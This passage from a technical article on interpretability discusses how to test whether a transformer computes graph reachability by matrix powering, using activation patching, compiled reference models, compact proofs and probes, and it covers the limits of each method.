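| The nodes within two edges | Accuracy falls |

The contrast between the last two rows would be the best evidence for a reach of three. The two middle rows could help show whether the model needs walk counts or only the pattern of positive entries. If the third version fails and the second passes, the model needs the counts.

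Redwood Research recommends replacing activations with ones from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages. Later layers may never receive a zero in normal use, so an error might come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. This advice is harder to follow for reachability, because two random graphs rarely give a node the same set of reachable nodes. The experimenter would have to construct many graphs to supply the replacement activations and keep them similar to the training graphs.

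The method also has a known limitation because it checks only whether the model and the hypothesis treat the same inputs as equivalent. It can't distinguish a state that lists the nodes within three edges from one that lists the nodes more than three edges away, since each list determines the other.

Patching and scrubbing are both based on changing a quantity in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Geiger (2025) brings both methods into a general theory called causal abstraction.

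### Calibration on models with known algorithms

A surprising result might come from the test rather than the model. The experimenter should therefore try every test on models with known algorithms before drawing conclusions about a trained one.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces such models by turning programs written in RASP into weights. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation builds a table of which tokens attend to which, and "aggregate" averages the values of the selected tokens. A matrix-powering program could select the nodes whose rows overlap and combine those rows.

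However, Tracr's attention accepts only categories as inputs. The most direct translation would treat each possible row of A as its own category, of which there are up to 32 for five nodes and about a million for 20. The compiler would therefore suit only very small graphs. For larger ones, the disentangled transformer already provides hand-built reference models:

- With identity weights, it cubes the matrix.
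- With only a positive J part, it compares degrees. It should pass the renumbering check and connect everything in both the six-cycle and the two triangles.
- With an adjacency mask, it advances one edge per layer.

A procedure that can't tell these three apart would be of little use on a trained model. But telling them apart would not show that the procedure works on trained models, because compiled and hand-built weights are unusually tidy. Tracr, for example, gives each variable its own dimensions in the hidden state, which makes probing easy. Lindner and colleagues also compressed their compiled models so that variables had to share dimensions.

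*InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers with more realistic weights. Of these, 85 learned through training to follow the algorithms of Tracr models, and one more follows a simplified circuit from GPT-2. Training continued until swapping any variable of the algorithm had the predicted effect in every validation case, and interfering with the rest of the network had no effect. One could train a standard transformer in the same way to perform matrix powering, using the single-flip prediction for the two chains as one of the training conditions.

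Ordinary training can also produce a network whose algorithm is known. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-layer graph neural network that computes distances from one starting node. Earlier work had proved that such a network must learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm if it has a suitable training set and a penalty that favours few weights. The algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance using its neighbours' distances, so it advances one edge per step.

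He and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from the gradient instead of running the network once for each patch. Out of 18,240 connections between neurons, the method recovered the ten-parameter circuit that the theory predicts, so it works on at least one rival to matrix powering.

They also trained a network to simultaneously compute distances and carry out a breadth-first search, which finds the reachable nodes. Its circuits showed that it took a shortcut by deriving the search results from the distances. They would not have found this by checking only whether the search results were correct.

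## What the tests cannot establish

A model might pass all of these tests without using matrix powering. The tests cover a tiny share of all possible graphs, and the tools for examining hidden states can introduce structure that the model lacks. Most of these problems can be partly remedied, but often only by making a narrower claim.

### Different procedures with the same answers

There are about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ graphs on 20 labelled nodes, and about 6 × 10³⁸ would remain even if a model treated renumbered graphs as identical. So a model could answer correctly on a million test graphs and still fail on a family that nobody tested. Ye and colleagues found the weakness in their first standard transformer only because they tried chains and cliques.

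Very small graphs are an exception. Eight nodes allow about 268 million labelled graphs, so an experimenter could run a small model on all of them. This would settle what the model answers, but not how it gets there, because different procedures can agree on every graph. In the five-node chain 1–2–3–4–5, for example, node 1 could store any of these lists after one layer:

| What node 1 stores | Entries for nodes 1 to 5 |
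|---|---|
| The number of three-step walks | 4, 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Whether such a walk exists | yes, yes, yes, yes, no |
| The distance, up to three edges | 0, 1, 2, 3, none |

To extend the distances, a model would use matrix multiplication with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. All three procedures triple their reach with every layer. A two-layer model with a limit of nine edges is therefore equally consistent with each of them, and with any other rule whose reach triples per layer.

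The three are arguably versions of the same algorithm, since they combine the same tables in the same order and differ only in their arithmetic. That difference hardly matters when testing whether a model joins results for all pairs of nodes. But a model that gathers all the edges at one token and solves the problem there uses a different method, and only tests of the hidden states can rule that out.

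### What a proof about the weights adds

A proof can cover every graph. Ye and colleagues proved that identity weights give correct answers within capacity, but trained weights only come close to that pattern. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how to derive guarantees for the trained weights themselves. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attended far more to larger numbers and copied what they attended to.

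Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second runs that calculation on one model's weights to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. Wherever the explanation leaves out part of the model, the calculation assumes that part lowers accuracy as much as possible.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
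|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of it, with fewer cases to check | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running a model on every possible input can prove a guarantee about its accuracy without any understanding of how the model works. A guarantee is therefore evidence for a mechanism, such as matrix powering, only if its proof is much shorter than an exhaustive check. There are too many 20-node graphs to check them all, so a proof for graphs of that size would have to exploit some structure in the weights.

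*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations produced by any other method. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used them to judge explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They could derive no useful guarantee from either of the two explanations that earlier researchers had proposed. Their own explanation, which unites the two, yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time that an exhaustive check took. It yielded no guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation.

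They also repeated an earlier set of causal interventions on a network that could not work as one of the older explanations claimed, and the results still pointed in the same direction as those that had seemed to support it. Passing an intervention test can therefore be weak evidence for a mechanism. A proof may also fail because its assumptions were too pessimistic, so its failure is only weak evidence against a mechanism.

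Pessimistic worst-case bounds would be a serious problem for reachability. Suppose that each of the 256 weights in the one-layer disentangled model with eight nodes is within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. A proof that uses only this fact has to allow for every error being +ε, which adds a J part. In a graph made of a six-node clique and a separate pair of joined nodes, this raises the output between the two components to 18.4ε. A connected pair three edges apart may have an output of only 1/8, so once ε exceeds about 0.007, the proof can't guarantee that any threshold separates connected from unconnected pairs.

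Errors with random signs would largely cancel, but a worst-case proof must cover the case where they add up. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated three weight matrices separately. The limit they proved on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their models had one layer and no feed-forward networks, so proving a useful limit for a standard transformer would probably be even harder.

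### A probe that does the computing itself

The adjacency matrix A determines reachability, so a probe that receives only A has enough information to compute it. For example, a probe can multiply the rows of two nodes entry by entry and add up the products. In the five-node chain, the rows of nodes 1 and 3 are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). The products add up to 1, so the probe correctly classifies the nodes as at most two edges apart. For nodes 1 and 4, which are three edges apart, the products add up to 0.

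This simple probe recovers A² perfectly before any layer of the model has run. A stronger probe that reads all the rows can square the matrix three times, which covers paths of eight edges. If researchers applied such a probe to a hidden state that still contained A, they would recover A⁸ whether or not the model had computed it.

A layer can make information about the graph easier to extract, but it cannot add information that was absent from the input. A probe's success therefore has to be compared with what the same probe achieves on the input. Restricting the probe to one node's token, as in the test procedure above, makes this comparison more informative.

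If the model copies the whole graph to every token, a nonlinear probe could compute reachability from a single token, so restricting the probe to one token is not enough to show that the model computes reachability itself. A fair baseline would give the probe the entire edge list.

Even a fair probe can find information that the model does not use. Aswal and colleagues could read a frontier from a GPT-2 model whose answers hardly depended on it. Activation patching addresses this problem but raises others.

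### More than one explanation can fit

Even if the results of probing and patching both agree with matrix powering, another algorithm might agree with them equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

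Starting from the network, they found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate steps to neurons so that every swap of activations had the predicted effect. These included matches for both algorithms.

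The result holds under conditions that favour ambiguity. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, and the search accepted any reading that was consistent on them. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A reachability model has to answer for many pairs of nodes on many graphs, which may constrain it in a similar way. But larger networks had more explanations: the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

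Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two explanations both predict how a model responds to new inputs and interventions, either may be enough for practical purposes. Both can also be true. With identity weights, the second layer of the disentangled transformer produces A⁴ both as A² times A² and as A times A³, so there is no single answer to which product it uses.

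This reply doesn't cover explanations that disagree about untested graphs. Distinguishing between those requires a graph or a patch on which their predictions differ. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough.

### Mappings that can match any algorithm

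To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from hidden states to the algorithm's variables. In a disentangled transformer each matrix has its own place, but in a standard one the researchers may have to train the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a search can succeed too easily. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, it can match a network to any algorithm for its task under five conditions:

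- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition explains most of the result, because a mapping that can identify the input can also carry out the algorithm on it. The third condition then lets the mapping produce a hidden state that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. For example, the mapping could take the state of a model that uses frontier search, recover all the graph's edges, square the matrix and write back a state with the right effect, so that all the powering would take place in the mapping.

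The theorem proves only that a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings by training. In one task, a language model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Nonlinear mappings perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, which could not do the task. But the match was poor when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data.

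A possible remedy for that failure is to train the mapping on one family of graphs and test it on another. For example, a mapping trained on random graphs should still work on long chains. This makes an accidental match less likely but isn't guaranteed to rule one out.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate or rescale a hidden state but can't run an algorithm on it. In the name task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much a linear mapping can enlarge a vector. However, linear mappings miss anything a network stores in a nonlinear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, though it reports no known confirmed case in a pretrained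 large language model.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and they note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Tests for reachability can sometimes avoid this question. The patching test on two ten-node chains needs no trained mapping, because it copies node 7's whole state and predicts which single answer will flip. It can also support a claim about where the network represents a variable, which a match under interventions doesn't establish by itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm leaves that location open.

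### When a better score goes to a worse circuit

To find the circuit, the part of a model that performs a task, researchers often replace the signals from everything else and check whether the output stays the same. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how well it preserves the output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score.

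The study used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in *InterpBench* models with known mechanisms. It measured each circuit's faithfulness and behaviour. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched those of the intact model. Behaviour was, for most tasks, how often the circuit's answers matched the intact model's on separate prompts. Two circuits of equal size counted as misranked if the one with worse behaviour had the better faithfulness score.

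Among circuits that four automated search methods found in the pretrained models, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These figures come from the mildest type of replacement, which uses activations from other prompts. The circuits ranked too high were worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Replacing activations with zeros could cause much larger errors. In a set of deliberately altered circuits for comparing years, it raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits ranked too high were then worse by an average of 25.5 points.

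Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the circuit under study. They selected 100 misranked pairs and, for each pair, tried restoring up to 50 combinations of the intact model's signals. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and separate prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, but its strength also depends on how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

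Geng and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their study. Their measure of behaviour is based on a circuit's answers, and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism that the intact model uses. The measure also relies on replaced signals, so the study is in part comparing two imperfect scores. Still, the results are a reason not to accept a proposed matrix-powering circuit just because it scores better than a frontier-search circuit. Its advantage should at least hold under several types of replacement.

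### Hidden states that no graph produces

A patch can also put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods produced states outside the natural range in real models.

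A patched state that differs from those produced by natural inputs is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers. But in a small hand-built network, Grant and colleagues showed that a patch could change the answer by activating a neuron that was inactive on every natural input. The changed answer would seem to confirm a hypothesis about the normal mechanism, even though that mechanism never uses the neuron.

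The patch on the two chains has this problem because it copies node 7's state from a graph without the edge between nodes 9 and 10. Node 7's state then no longer records node 10 as within three edges, while node 10's state still records node 7 as within three edges. No undirected graph produces both records. Replacing every state that differs between the two graphs would remove the contradiction, but the model would then just be processing the second graph.

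A control patch can help test whether a mismatch between two nodes' states changes the answers by itself. Suppose that the second graph instead has an extra edge between nodes 8 and 10. Node 7's state then records more walks to node 10, so it also disagrees with node 10's state, but the same nodes remain within three edges of node 7. If the model powers matrices, no answers should change. If some do, the mismatch may be responsible.

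Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem directly, by training the intervention to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, they could do this without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They caution that smaller deviations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### An answer that varies with the graph

Trained weights can combine matrix powering with the degree heuristic, so the question of whether a model does matrix powering may not have a yes or no answer. How much each contributes depends on the graph. The table uses the earlier example of a first layer with λ₂₂ = 1 and γ₂₂ = 0.05, where the attention score is the A² entry plus 0.05 times the product of the degrees.

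| Pair of nodes | A² entry | Product of degrees | Share of the score from degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one four-node clique | 4 | 16 | 17% |
| First and third in a four-node chain | 1 | 6 | 23% |
| Both in one eight-node clique | 8 | 64 | 29% |
| In two separate four-node cliques | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The effect on the answers varies even more. If any positive output means "connected", removing the degree part changes no answers for the eight-node clique. For the two four-node cliques, removing it corrects the answers for 16 of the 28 pairs. For a chain of eight nodes, removing it makes a one-layer model miss the ten pairs that are more than three edges apart. A researcher who tested only connected graphs of diameter 3 or less would see no change in the answers.

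A figure such as "90% matrix powering" therefore means little without a description of the test graphs. A more useful report would give the number of answers that depend on each part for each family of graphs, counting connected and unconnected pairs separately. Even then, the figures would apply only to those families.

### From small models to larger ones

A result from one trained model may not hold for another with the same design. Only 55 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained fitted their explanation, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The looped models of Sesodia and colleagues also varied between runs, whereas all 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained found the largest number in much the same way. Researchers who find evidence of matrix powering in one trained model should therefore repeat the tests on models trained from many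 starting points before attributing it to the architecture or the training data.

Softmax attention, unlike the attention in the simplified models, gives more total weight to non-matching tokens as their number grows. Suppose one token matches a query and its score is 7.5 higher than all the others. The other tokens together receive about 1% of the attention when there are 20 tokens in total, 7% when there are 128, and 36% when there are 1,000. If the extra attention goes to nodes in other components, it can create false connections, which the next layer may spread further. With ReLU attention, a token with a score of zero contributes nothing, however large the graph is. A softmax model might therefore carry out matrix powering well on small graphs and lose accuracy on large ones while using the same method on both.

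Ye and colleagues found that limiting the diameter of the training graphs also helped a more standard transformer, so the benefit doesn't depend on the disentangled design. Their proof that no model reaches beyond 3ᴸ assumes non-negative weights and their particular form of attention. The limit is therefore unproven for a language model that reads a list of edges, though it is a useful hypothesis to test.

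Several of the objections also rest on small systems. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in networks with a handful of neurons, and the silent neuron described by Grant and colleagues was in a network built for the purpose. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models needs to show why. For reachability, a practical start would be to train several transformers to carry out known algorithms and count how many wrong explanations pass all the tests.
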